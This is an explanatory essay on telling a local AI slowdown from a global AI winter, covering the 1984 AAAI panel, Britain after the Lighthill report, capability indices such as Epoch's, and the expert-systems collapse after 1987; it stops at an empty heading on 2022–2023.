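# Telling a local AI slowdown from a global AI winter

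## AI winters, slowdowns and how each is measured

An AI winter is a large and lasting fall in funding for and interest in artificial intelligence (AI), usually after it fails to meet expectations. A slowdown is a fall in the pace of AI work. It is local if it happens in one jurisdiction or company while others carry on, and global if it happens across all the places that do most of the work, whatever the cause. People use these terms loosely, so a headline about AI slowing down may refer to a law that keeps one product out of one country, a company that has stopped training new models for a few weeks, or investors everywhere losing faith at once.

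Confusing a local slowdown with a global winter leads to mistakes. An investor who mistakes a national regulation for the start of a winter may sell too early. A campaigner who counts one company's pause as progress towards slowing AI may find that competitors did the work instead.

### The 1984 panel

The phrase "AI winter" goes back at least to a panel at the 1984 annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas. The field was booming. Companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and governments in the United States, Japan and Europe were paying for large research programmes. The panel's chairman, Drew McDermott of Yale University, began by describing the "deep unease" of the field's veterans. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues published the transcript in 1985 as *The Dark Ages of AI*.

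He then sketched a worst case. Within five years the Strategic Computing Initiative, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, collapses because its self-driving vehicles don't drive. Japan's government abandons its Fifth Generation computer project. Every startup fails, the large companies lose interest, and the backlash is so strong that "you can't get money for anything connected with AI". Researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He told the audience that some people already called this the AI winter, a play on "nuclear winter", the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He said he thought this scenario was unlikely, and so was a milder version of it.

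Later accounts often get the speakers wrong. IndiaAI, an Indian government portal, and a copy of Wikipedia's *AI winter* archived in 2014 both credit the warning to Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky. Schank, a Yale researcher, was on the panel, but Minsky, the MIT pioneer, was not. Minsky's name comes up because another speaker had just met him at a seminar on AI run by Isaac Asimov. The other panellists were Mitchell Waldrop of *Science* magazine, Ron Ohlander of DARPA (whose name is missing from the published byline), B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University and John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (unrelated to the chairman of the same surname).

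The archived article also describes the winter as a chain reaction in which pessimism among AI researchers spreads to the press and leads to severe funding cuts, which end serious research. The printed discussion contains no such chain, although people repeat it as the panel's prediction, and several speakers would have rejected parts of it. Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and worried instead about big business. He said large companies were staffing AI groups with people who had read a book or two. He feared that these groups would disappoint and that the companies' presidents would then complain to officials senior enough to cut the research budget.

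John McDermott doubted that disappointment leads to cuts at all. He considered four things a customer might be wrong about: what AI systems can do, how much training their builders need, how often projects succeed, and how few mistakes a finished system makes. In each case, he argued, a customer who learns the truth is better informed and has no obvious reason to stop paying. An audience member objected that much of the big money came from exactly the companies with inflated hopes. Ohlander expected a shakeout among companies but steady government funding, and Chandrasekaran suggested that an "AI dusk" might be healthier than the boom.

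In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh finds that much of the chairman's scenario had come true by the end of the decade, although the chairman had given it low odds, and that a two-decade slump followed. Haigh also gives some support to Schank's mechanism, since he finds that the market for expert-system software shrank because most companies struggled to build the in-house skills to use it. He gives the press almost no role in his explanation. The chain from gloom to lost money to the end of research is therefore better treated as a hypothesis that could fail at any step than as a forecast that the 1984 panel made and history confirmed.

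### Cause and extent

Drew McDermott's scenario was a loss of confidence in several countries at once. An event with a different cause or extent would be of a different kind.

| Cause | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A ban, licensing rule or export control aimed at one country; a pause at one company | An agreement to slow among the countries that do most of the work |
| Lost confidence | One country's funders give up on AI, as Britain's largely did after 1973 | Funders in most places withdraw together, as in the 1984 scenario |

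"Policy" here means a deliberate decision by a government or company to slow AI. A budget cut can fall in either row, depending on what the people who made it believed. A government may restrict AI because it thinks the technology is powerful enough to be dangerous, or stop funding it because it thinks the research will produce nothing. Recovery probably differs between the two cases. When a restriction ends, the researchers, customers and capital may still be available, but funders who have lost confidence need new results to persuade them, and in Haigh's account that took about twenty years.

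One cause can also affect the other. A harsh rule in one country may frighten investors well beyond it, and a funding collapse may leave a government with little reason to regulate.

Even the AI slump after the 1980s may not have been worldwide. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and he warns that English-language histories have treated AI as an almost entirely Anglo-American project. South Korea's share of the world's AI work was presumably small at the time, so its growth doesn't show that the winter was local, but it is a reason not to call a winter global on American and British evidence alone.

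### Money and pace

An AI winter is a drop in funding and interest, while a slowdown is a drop in the pace of research. They often occur together because researchers need salaries and computers, but either can happen alone.

In the 1984 transcript, Schank describes research slowing during a boom. He retold a conversation with an official of ARPA, the defence agency, who had more money for scientific research than there were scientists to spend it on. Industry was paying people so much to develop products that the agency's grants could not compete. Schank complained that fewer people were working on the hard problems, even as he found more reasons why they were hard. He had started companies himself, as he acknowledged, so he was an interested party, and he offered no figures. Still, his complaint describes a slowdown in one activity, basic research, while AI had more money than ever.

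In the opposite case, funding falls but the work continues. Histories of AI often describe the years after 1973, when British support for the field shrank, as the "first AI winter". Haigh points out that membership of the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership is only a proxy, because it counts people who wanted a newsletter, not discoveries, and it can grow while the field's best-funded laboratories shrink. Still, this growth is hard to reconcile with a whole field in retreat.

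Renaming also makes a slowdown harder to measure. Work on neural networks, the approach behind today's AI, picked up in the 1980s and continued through the slump under labels such as machine learning and pattern recognition. A funder's records would show less money for "AI" even while some of the most important work in the history of AI was going on.

### Scope, reach and rate

Three questions settle most of what a slowdown amounts to.

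A slowdown's scope is the activity it affects, whether research, training, release, use, investment or construction. A developer can still train its next chatbot after one country bans use of the current one, and can keep selling existing products during a pause in training. DARPA's retreat from speech recognition in the 1970s was narrow in scope. When someone in the 1984 audience asked about it, Ohlander replied that most of the agency's AI programme had stayed intact.

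Reach is the share of the world's AI work that a measure affects, directly or through trade and supply. Suppose three regions do 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the world's work, and a measure halves the smallest region's output. The measure directly affects 10 per cent of the work, and the world total falls by 5 per cent. This is drastic for people in the smallest region. But the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems that exist anywhere at a given time, does not move if those systems come from the largest region.

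If the largest region instead cuts its output by one fourteenth, the world total falls by the same 5 per cent. But the lost work may include the training of the next leading model, so the frontier may well advance later than it would have. A single percentage can't describe both effects, because the world total is a sum and the frontier is a maximum. A cut's reach can also exceed the region's own output. If the smallest region made a component that the other two needed and could not replace quickly, halving its production would affect far more than a tenth of the world's work.

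Some of the lost work may not be lost. Leakage is activity that a restriction in one place moves to another place. In the example the smallest region gives up 5 units of work out of the world's 100. If companies and researchers carry 3 of those units to the other regions, the world total falls by only 2. In general:

world loss = reach × size of the cut × (1 − share that leaks)

which here gives 0.10 × 0.50 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.02. The formula assumes that a unit of work is worth the same everywhere. If the researchers who leave join the leading laboratories, a local restriction could even bring the frontier forward a little. Leakage is also easy to confuse with renaming: in both cases the local figures fall by more than the world's work does, but renamed work never left the country.

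Rate is the speed of progress, and a slowdown can affect it in two ways. It can impose a fixed delay, after which work resumes at the old speed, or it can lower the speed for as long as it lasts. If a measure of capability rises by 14 points a year, roughly as the index described below has done, a complete six-month halt leaves it 7 points, or six months, behind its former path. That gap stays the same if the old speed then returns. A rule that halves the speed also leaves the measure 7 points behind after one year, but the gap grows to 14 points after two years and 28 after four, which equals two years of progress at the old speed.

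So someone with only a year of data could not tell a fixed delay from a lower rate of progress without knowing the cause. This matters for arguments about pauses because critics and defenders often have different cases in mind. A critic who says that a pause gains only a few months is thinking of a fixed delay, while a defender who expects the benefit to grow each year is assuming a lower rate.

A halt in training may also set a developer back by less than the halt's length, because the developer can catch up afterwards. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from a research institute that tracks AI's progress, puts the doubling time of the world's AI computing capacity at seven months as of January 2026. If a developer stopped training for six months but kept installing chips at that pace, it would restart with about 1.8 times its earlier computing power. Whether it could then catch up depends on how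 much of progress comes from computing power and how much from experiments it did not run during the halt. The scope of the halt also matters, since a halt that stopped construction as well would leave the developer without that extra computing power.

### What each measure captures and misses

Investment is the most direct measure of a winter but a poor measure of a slowdown. It reflects funders' expectations, which can fall long before existing laboratories run out of money. Investment can also rise without buying more work. In the 1980s, as in Schank's story, a shortage of specialists drove up wages, so part of each extra dollar went to paying the same people more.

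Publication counts measure research more directly, but they miss results that companies keep private and work that researchers don't call AI. Counts of how often the term appears in general texts depend even more on the label. Haigh reports that by 2010 a large collection of English texts mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak, and that the rate was still falling. Deep learning rose within a few years, but the count gave no sign of this because it tracked only the popularity of a term in one language.

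Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, is harder to relabel. It shows whether the hardware needed for progress is growing, but not how that hardware is used, so a halt in training could go unnoticed if operators switched the same machines to serving customers. It also misses better algorithms, which get more out of the same hardware. Data centres take time to build, so capacity ordered before a slowdown keeps arriving after it has begun.

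None of these measures AI systems' capability. The usual tools for that are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Scores may therefore stop rising because the benchmark has too few hard questions left, not because AI progress has slowed.

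The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the method, borrows from item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the calculation estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, from one large table of results. In symbols, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

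score = σ(α<sub>b</sub> × (C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about one half. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. A benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, two models can share a scale without having taken a single test in common.

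The index's units are arbitrary. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025, and only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR.

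A December 2025 analysis by Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A newer Epoch AI estimate, which includes models up to August 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (trained to work through a problem in steps before answering) appeared. Models without that training improved by 6 points a year. The two estimates start from different dates, and Epoch recalculates every score when new results come in, so the drop from 15 to 14 is not evidence of a slowdown. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, scored 144.6 in one Epoch table and 146.5 in a later one, though the model had not changed. That revision equals about a month and a half of progress at 14 points a year.

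The same table helps show how long a stall must last before it is meaningful. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model beat it until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later. Someone watching this index in February 2024 could reasonably have concluded that progress had stopped, but it soon sped up. From April 2025 to June 2026 the gaps between record scores were much shorter, from about three weeks to two months. The last record in the table, 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, has a 90 per cent interval of 159.3 to 165.8, which spans more than five months' progress. Neighbouring models probably share part of that uncertainty, so comparisons between them may be more precise than the interval suggests. Even so, the index will not show a pause of a few weeks at one company.

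Epoch AI acknowledges other weaknesses. Developers can tune their models to the benchmarks, which inflates the scores, and a highly specialised model may score low despite being excellent at its own task. Epoch tested for the 2024 acceleration using four measures of capability, including METR's task lengths and a combined mathematics score. METR's series also sped up, in October 2024. This is only partly reassuring, because developers aim at much the same kinds of task that test-makers choose, so the measures are not fully independent.

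The index includes only models with at least four benchmark results, so it usually misses models that a company trains but doesn't release. A halt in releases can therefore look like a halt in progress. The frontier series follows only the best model, so it would not show AI work collapsing in every country except the one that produced that model.

Lag is the number of months by which one country's best models trail the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Lag shrinks if the trailing country speeds up or the leading one slows down, so a shorter lag is evidence of a slowdown only alongside a measure of the frontier itself.

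These capability figures cover only recent years. Epoch has extended its scores back to December 2021 and advises caution with any from before 2023. No such index exists for the 1970s and 1980s, so the evidence consists of budgets, membership lists, publication counts and the recollections of people who had a stake in the outcome.

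## Britain after the Lighthill report, 1973–1983

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, published a survey of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill. He thought the central part of the field had failed, and British AI spent most of the following decade short of money and standing. The evidence for this British slump is fairly good, though it includes few numbers. There is only weak evidence that the slump was worldwide, although popular histories often date the first global AI winter from Lighthill's report.

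### Why the Council wanted a survey

Britain's two main AI groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex. In 1966 Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker, became head of a new Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception at Edinburgh. Two Cambridge scientists joined him: Richard Gregory, a psychologist, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had become interested in memory. The three disagreed from the start, because Michie wanted to work out how to build intelligent robots and the other two wanted to use computers to study the mind. Gregory, who had handled much of the department's administration, left for Bristol in 1970, and those who stayed also disagreed about who should take over his duties.

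Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, writes that the Council commissioned Lighthill in reaction to this discord. Howe had taken over Gregory's group and saw the quarrels from inside. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, gives more weight to money. Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, writes that Edinburgh and Sussex both wanted expensive American computers and that the Council doubted AI was delivering what its researchers had promised.

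The Council's chairman, Brian Flowers, wrote to Lighthill in September 1971. Lighthill was a Cambridge professor known for his work on fluids, and his lack of background in AI was supposed to make him impartial. He called his report a "highly personal view" and billed for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day.

The historian Jon Agar examined Lighthill's papers for *What is science for?* (2020) and found that the Council had given Lighthill, an apparently independent reviewer, a "preliminary steer". In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh writes that the Council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. This goes further than Agar's finding, because a funder can hint at the answer it expects without having decided whom to cut. Agar also shows that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best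 research stays close to practical problems, so he might well have reached the same verdict without any steer.

### Lighthill's three categories

The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains Lighthill's survey of AI research and four replies. Lighthill sorted the research into three categories by purpose. Category A, Advanced Automation, covered machines for useful jobs such as reading print or assembling products. Category C covered computer models of the central nervous system, which researchers could check against data from psychology and neurobiology. Category B, for both "Bridge" and "Building Robots", lay between them. It included programs that played chess, stacked blocks or conversed about a toy world, which imitated a human ability without doing a useful job or explaining how a brain works.

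In a 1965 report for the same Council, Michie had divided the field much as Lighthill later did. He pictured it as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have borrowed this picture, directly or indirectly.

Lighthill thought work on automation (category A) and brain models (category C) had made respectable progress, though less than its researchers had hoped. But in his view automation belonged with engineering, and brain models belonged with biology and psychology. Only category B, the bridge between them, could join them into a single field with a claim to its own support. If B had failed, he argued, there was no good reason to fund "AI" as such.

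Lighthill judged that it had failed, mainly because of the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves problems by trial has to search through possible sequences of steps. With ten options at each step, there are a million sequences after six steps and a trillion after twelve, so a faster computer barely helps. Programs avoided this problem only when people supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements, worked well for that reason. The best chess programs had reached the level of a county club player, and Lighthill credited their judgement of positions to the humans who wrote them.

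Lighthill considered the strongest counterexample, Terry Winograd's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Winograd's program could discuss and rearrange blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill admired it greatly but noted that a large computer could barely hold a slow conversation about that tiny world. He expected the combinatorial explosion to return in a larger world.

Lighthill predicted that AI would split up over the next 25 years, with automation and brain modelling both making substantial progress within neighbouring disciplines. Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018) says he placed real benefits at least 25 years away, but he did so only for general-purpose machines. He did not recommend particular cuts or offer costed proposals, and the published version of his report leaves out his comments on individual British projects.

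### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, answered that B should stand for "basic" research, which aimed to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, whether or not they were useful or matched the brain. He thought most of the new ideas had spread from B to A and C, including list-processing languages, which let programs handle symbols as well as numbers. He also defended work on robots, arguing that researchers had not realised how messy real images were until they tried to make a machine interpret them. AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and much of their work was finding ways round it.

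Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of aerodynamics. He also complained that Lighthill had listed leading Americans among his sources without asking for their opinions. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill and thought the label "artificial intelligence" did more harm than good. But he warned that it would be "disastrous" to conclude that AI deserved no support.

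Longuet-Higgins is harder to place. He praised Lighthill's critique and suggested "cognitive science" as a better name for the worthwhile part of AI. But in his printed comment he also expressed sympathy for Sutherland's idea of basic AI, because the same general problems kept turning up in language, vision and chess. Bushell nevertheless puts him firmly on Lighthill's side.

John McCarthy of Stanford University, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", made the most direct objection in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”*. He argued that Lighthill's three categories left out what he considered AI's main scientific activity, the study of information and problem-solving independently of any application or animal. Lighthill had pointed to automatic aircraft landing as a success for conventional engineering. McCarthy replied that this worked because the runway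 was straight, clear and equipped with radio signals, and that landing on an unprepared dirt strip that might have cows on it would need AI. But he also criticized the field, calling it "only moderately successful" and complaining of researchers who got a computer to do something new without explaining how it worked.

Much of the disagreement was about how long a funder should wait for a hard science to pay off. Lighthill, McCarthy, Michie and Gregory debated on television at the Royal Institution in June 1973. McCarthy (1990) recalled pointing out that physicists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it. Lighthill, an expert on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. McCarthy regretted that the BBC left the exchange out of the broadcast, because it would have shown viewers how readily Lighthill gave up on a science. Lighthill was right that general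 learning systems with broad knowledge would not arrive in the twentieth century, but that doesn't settle whether Britain should have stopped funding the research.

### What Britain lost

Bushell writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the report, but neither he nor Howe gives amounts. An overview attached to the online copy of the report describes a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics and at the Council, lasting almost a decade. Howe's history contains nearly the same sentence, so one probably copied the other. Williams, Galanos and Yang (2024) call the period "a lean time for AI in the UK" in *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, but they say they relied heavily on Howe. Several accounts that appear independent therefore rest largely on Howe, an insider.

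The best-documented losses are at Edinburgh. In 1974 a committee appointed by the university recommended keeping AI research but replacing its several departments with a single Department of Artificial Intelligence. Michie moved to a small separate unit and Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. This was a university reorganisation with roots in the old quarrels, so not all of it should be counted as a cut by the Council. By 1979 the new department had only four academic staff. Two prominent members, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, moved to computer science at the same university that year, so part of the shortage may be due to their transfer. Neither Howe nor Williams and colleagues give a staff figure for 1973, so the size of the fall cannot be calculated.

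In a letter of November 1982, which Agar quotes, Lighthill defended his own report, claiming that the change of direction and organisation had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". A month earlier, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer had reviewed British AI and recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Since Needham had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973, his judgement that Edinburgh needed rebuilding carries some weight.

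There is little evidence of cuts at other universities. *Contemporary Cybernetics* summarises an evaluation by the consultant Erik Arnold, who found that by the early 1980s Britain had very few AI scientists and probably only one university department capable of research and development in the field. That is consistent with a national decline, but British AI was already small before the Lighthill report. Alonso, who studied the early records of the country's AI society, counted 60 members in 1965, some of them outside Edinburgh.

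British AI research continued after Lighthill's report, contrary to the legend that the report ended it. Edinburgh's Freddy II robot, which could pick wooden parts out of a heap and assemble a toy, ran until 1976 even though it was the kind of project Lighthill had criticised. Longuet-Higgins supervised a 1977 thesis on computer vision by Geoffrey Hinton, later a leading figure in neural networks. Alan Bundy's group wrote a program that solved school mechanics problems stated in English. Teaching grew too. The department started undergraduate courses in 1974 and 1978, and the University of Edinburgh opened a postgraduate programme in the study of the mind in 1978.

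### The Alvey programme

Research from the lean years helped to restore funding. David Warren at Edinburgh developed an efficient version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Howe writes that it strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project, the national computer programme announced in 1981. British officials feared falling behind and asked John Alvey of British Telecom to lead an inquiry. The resulting Alvey programme's directorate opened in June 1983. *Alvey Programme*, in the archive catalogue AIM25, describes the programme as a direct response to the Japanese announcement.

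According to Policy@Manchester, British AI researchers called their part of the programme "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems" instead of AI to avoid the taint of Lighthill's review. Howe also credits the success of expert systems, which had shown companies that some AI was useful.

Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986) puts Alvey's budget at £350 million, with £200 million from the government and the rest from industry. A minister told Parliament that by July 1985 the directorate had allocated £133 million of the government's share to 192 projects (Hansard, 1985). These sums are a poor measure of AI's recovery because the programme covered information technology in general. The staff count at Edinburgh is a narrower but better measure. With Alvey's help, the department there grew from 4 academics to 15.

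There is little sign that the cuts drove British researchers or projects abroad. The recorded moves are mostly within Britain. Longuet-Higgins went to Sussex, and Michie helped found the Turing Institute in Glasgow in 1983. The Scientist's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* reports that the programme won praise for "luring top scientists back to Britain", so some had presumably left. But Alvey hired in several fields, and the remark doesn't connect anyone's departure with Lighthill. Some travel would have happened anyway, since Sutherland wanted good young researchers to train in the United States and then return. The evidence is only anecdotal, so the share of British work that moved abroad can't be estimated.

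### Was there a wider winter?

The case for a wider winter rests mostly on events in the United States. ARPA, the American defence research agency, had reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world put together. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or any promise of specific results. Haigh describes how this changed in 1973, when Congress barred the agency from funding work without direct military relevance. The agency, renamed DARPA, attached more conditions to its grants, and responsibility for basic research shifted towards the civilian National Science Foundation. American funding for machine translation, a branch of AI, had already dried up after a critical report in 1966.

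These were real losses for the laboratories concerned. But Congress passed the 1973 law because it feared the military was gaining too much power over university research, not to slow AI or judge it. Howe thinks Lighthill's report also damaged confidence in the United States, though less than in Britain. Haigh finds it unclear how, or even whether, an attack on one British laboratory caused funders elsewhere to withdraw.

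Haigh's main evidence against a first AI winter is that membership of the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978, growing about 23 per cent a year. Membership of the whole association grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so the AI group's growth did not simply reflect the growth of computing in general. By 1978, one in eleven members belonged to the AI group. The main international AI conference drew nearly 1,000 people in 1977, and researchers founded a separate American AI association in 1979. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books through the decade.

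Haigh adds, in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, that seven AI textbooks appeared between 1971 and 1977, and that all eight of their authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford. So the field was spreading into ordinary teaching while a few institutions still shaped its ideas, which may explain how both accounts arose. The people who lost easy military funding were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs.

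Membership is a weak proxy, and Haigh's figures also provide little evidence about Britain because they come mainly from an American society and English-language books. Neither side offers a series of total AI budgets for the 1970s. The American case does not meet the interest criterion for an AI winter and remains unproven on funding, while Britain comes much closer to qualifying.

### How far the slump reached

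The British slump was narrow. It affected academic grants, especially for basic research, but nobody banned AI or told companies to stop using it. Lighthill had even endorsed work on industrial automation.

The British slowdown also affected only a small part of AI research. Michie wrote that the American AI effort was at least twenty times the size of Britain's, which means Britain did less than 5 per cent of the two countries' combined work. If Britain had lost half of its share and none had moved elsewhere, the combined total would have fallen by about 2.4 per cent. Michie wanted more money and so had a reason to stress how small Britain's effort was, but Haigh's account of ARPA's spending also suggests that the American effort was much larger. Other countries were also expanding. Lighthill mentioned a new £40 million Japanese programme to automate factory assembly, when Sutherland doubted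 that Britain could profitably spend £1 million on basic AI straight away.

The effect on the most advanced AI research was probably smaller still. Sutherland thought much British work was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories. Michie rejected this, and Williams and colleagues count Edinburgh among the world's few AI centres in the 1960s, alongside Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. Prolog shows that a small group could still influence research abroad. Even so, the leading American laboratories did not depend on British research to continue their work.

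Britain's loss looks more like about ten years of slower progress than a fixed delay. Research carried on with few staff, and the country trained fewer specialists than it might have. Sutherland had warned of this problem in 1972, when he wrote that Britain lacked the good researchers it would need to train more. The later histories give no estimate for 1983 to compare with the seven-year lag at the start, so they can't show whether that lag grew or stayed the same.

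## Two worldwide falls in funding: after 1987 and in 2022–2023

In the 1970s Britain's funders largely gave up on AI while the field grew elsewhere. After 1987 funders in several countries lost interest in AI at the same time, and the resulting slump is the best historical candidate for a global AI winter. Investors also cut AI funding in 2022 and again in 2023, but the technology was improving quickly. The comparison matters now because in late 2026 AI shares have fallen sharply while companies borrow heavily to build data centres.

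### The boom in expert systems

An expert system kept its if-then rules separate from the inference engine, the program that applied them. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote candidate rules, ran them on test cases and traced each mistake to the rule that caused it. Because the engine was separate, software companies could sell it without rules, as a "shell" that customers could fill with their own.

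The best-known example was XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' orders into working computer configurations. Its first version had 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, and Thomas Haigh writes in *Communications of the ACM* that almost every textbook or magazine discussion of expert systems repeated the success story. Startups multiplied, and Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, reports that commercial investment is usually estimated at about $1 billion in 1985 alone. Some of that money went to Lisp machines, expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used.

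Governments joined in, partly in reaction to one another. Japan promised that its Fifth Generation project would produce computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had co-founded three companies, campaigned for a national plan in response, presenting the project as a serious economic threat to the United States. DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. Britain started the Alvey programme, European governments jointly set up ESPRIT, and American companies formed a research consortium, MCC.

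MCC's most ambitious project was Cyc, an attempt to write down everyday common sense as a vast network of facts. Its leader, Douglas Lenat, estimated that writing down an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from the consortium. Those figures may describe MCC as a whole, because at Lenat's estimate 400 people would have finished the work in five years, and Cyc was still far from finished in 1994.

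These programmes also shared a technical assumption. According to Haigh, DARPA planned on the basis that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed better hardware. If that was wrong, the American programme and the commercial boom would both disappoint at about the same time.

### The collapse after 1987

The first problem was upkeep. Companies had bought expert systems to save on experts, but they had to hire new experts to maintain the rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own systems, which few other companies could afford.

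Senator also points to weaknesses in the products. Expert systems gave unreliable answers at the edges of their knowledge and could not learn. Expert-system shells sold badly because customers wanted the knowledge included, and collecting it was most of the cost. Some systems also solved too small a part of the job. For example, a program that diagnosed diseases did little for doctors, who spend little of their time on diagnosis.

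Lisp machines failed instead because general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun and Apollo cost much less, had far more customers and soon overtook them. So part of the AI hardware business would probably have disappeared even if expert systems had worked.

At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its flagship self-driving vehicle. The new head of its computing office had little faith in AI and cut funding for it deeply, and the agency turned towards high-performance computing. Haigh also blames the Reagan administration's general budget cuts, so disappointment with AI explains only part of the fall in funding. Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without producing the computers it had promised.

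The crash ended new investment and growth much faster than it ended the businesses. The outcome was not quite as bad as Drew McDermott's 1984 worst case, in which every startup failed within five years. Senator follows four leading expert-system companies and finds that none exists today. A British firm bought Carnegie Group in 1998, and Inference Corporation was sold in 1999. Teknowledge closed some time between 2007 and 2010, and Intellicorp sold its assets only in 2019.

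Interest in the field fell for longer. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, dropped sharply and reached its low point around 1999. Attendance did not fully recover until the early 2010s. By Senator's count, the field's conference for AI systems already in use published 30 papers in 1989, its first year, and 16 in 1993. Organisers decide how many papers to accept, so this drop is weak evidence of falling interest.

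This helps explain why historians disagree about dates. The usual dates, 1987 to 1993, cover the collapse of the expert-systems trade and the end of the big public programmes. Haigh instead describes a two-decade slump that lasted until interest in AI returned.

The evidence that the slump spread across countries is weaker. Most of it is American, the attendance total is not broken down by country, and South Korean funding rose during the early part of the slump. Japan's decision to end one ten-year programme doesn't show that Japanese spending on AI fell overall. Still, the United States did a large share of the world's AI research, and no country with a similar share is known to have continued as before. The period fits the definition of a global winter better than any other, though nobody has measured how widely the slump spread.

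### Research that continued

Universities changed more slowly than companies. Haigh has seen no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established researchers left for other fields in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and young researchers most.

Some of the most important work went on outside what people then called AI. In the 1970s a group at IBM led by Fred Jelinek began using statistics to recognize speech. They had a computer estimate from examples how likely each word was to follow another, instead of writing down rules of grammar. They needed an enormous amount of text, and found much of it in 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending an antitrust case. By 1984 their system could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000, although each sentence took a mainframe overnight.

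Computers then became cheap enough for the method to spread. IBM, which had never thought of Jelinek's work as AI, extended the method to translation in the late 1980s. By about 1992 it had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language research, and by the end of the 1990s consumers could buy dictation software for home computers.

Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units, followed a similar path. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a method for training networks with several layers. Bell Labs used neural networks to read handwritten digits, at first with data from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 the company NCR built this technology into machines that read cheques. In 2012 AlexNet, a network with many layers built by Hinton and two students, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and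 helped start the present boom.

Judea Pearl's work was part of AI. His Bayesian networks, which he set out in a 1988 book, represent a program's uncertain knowledge as probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. Leading researchers adopted the approach within a few years.

It is hard to tell whether the winter slowed this work. Haigh suggests that lost faith in the old methods made room for new ones, so the crash may have helped in some respects. Neural networks also needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in 1990, and a larger AI budget could not have bought much of either. But neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s, and more graduate students might have found out sooner what they could do. The crash clearly slowed the commercial use of expert systems, but it could have either slowed or sped up AI's long-run progress.

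### The dip of 2022–2023

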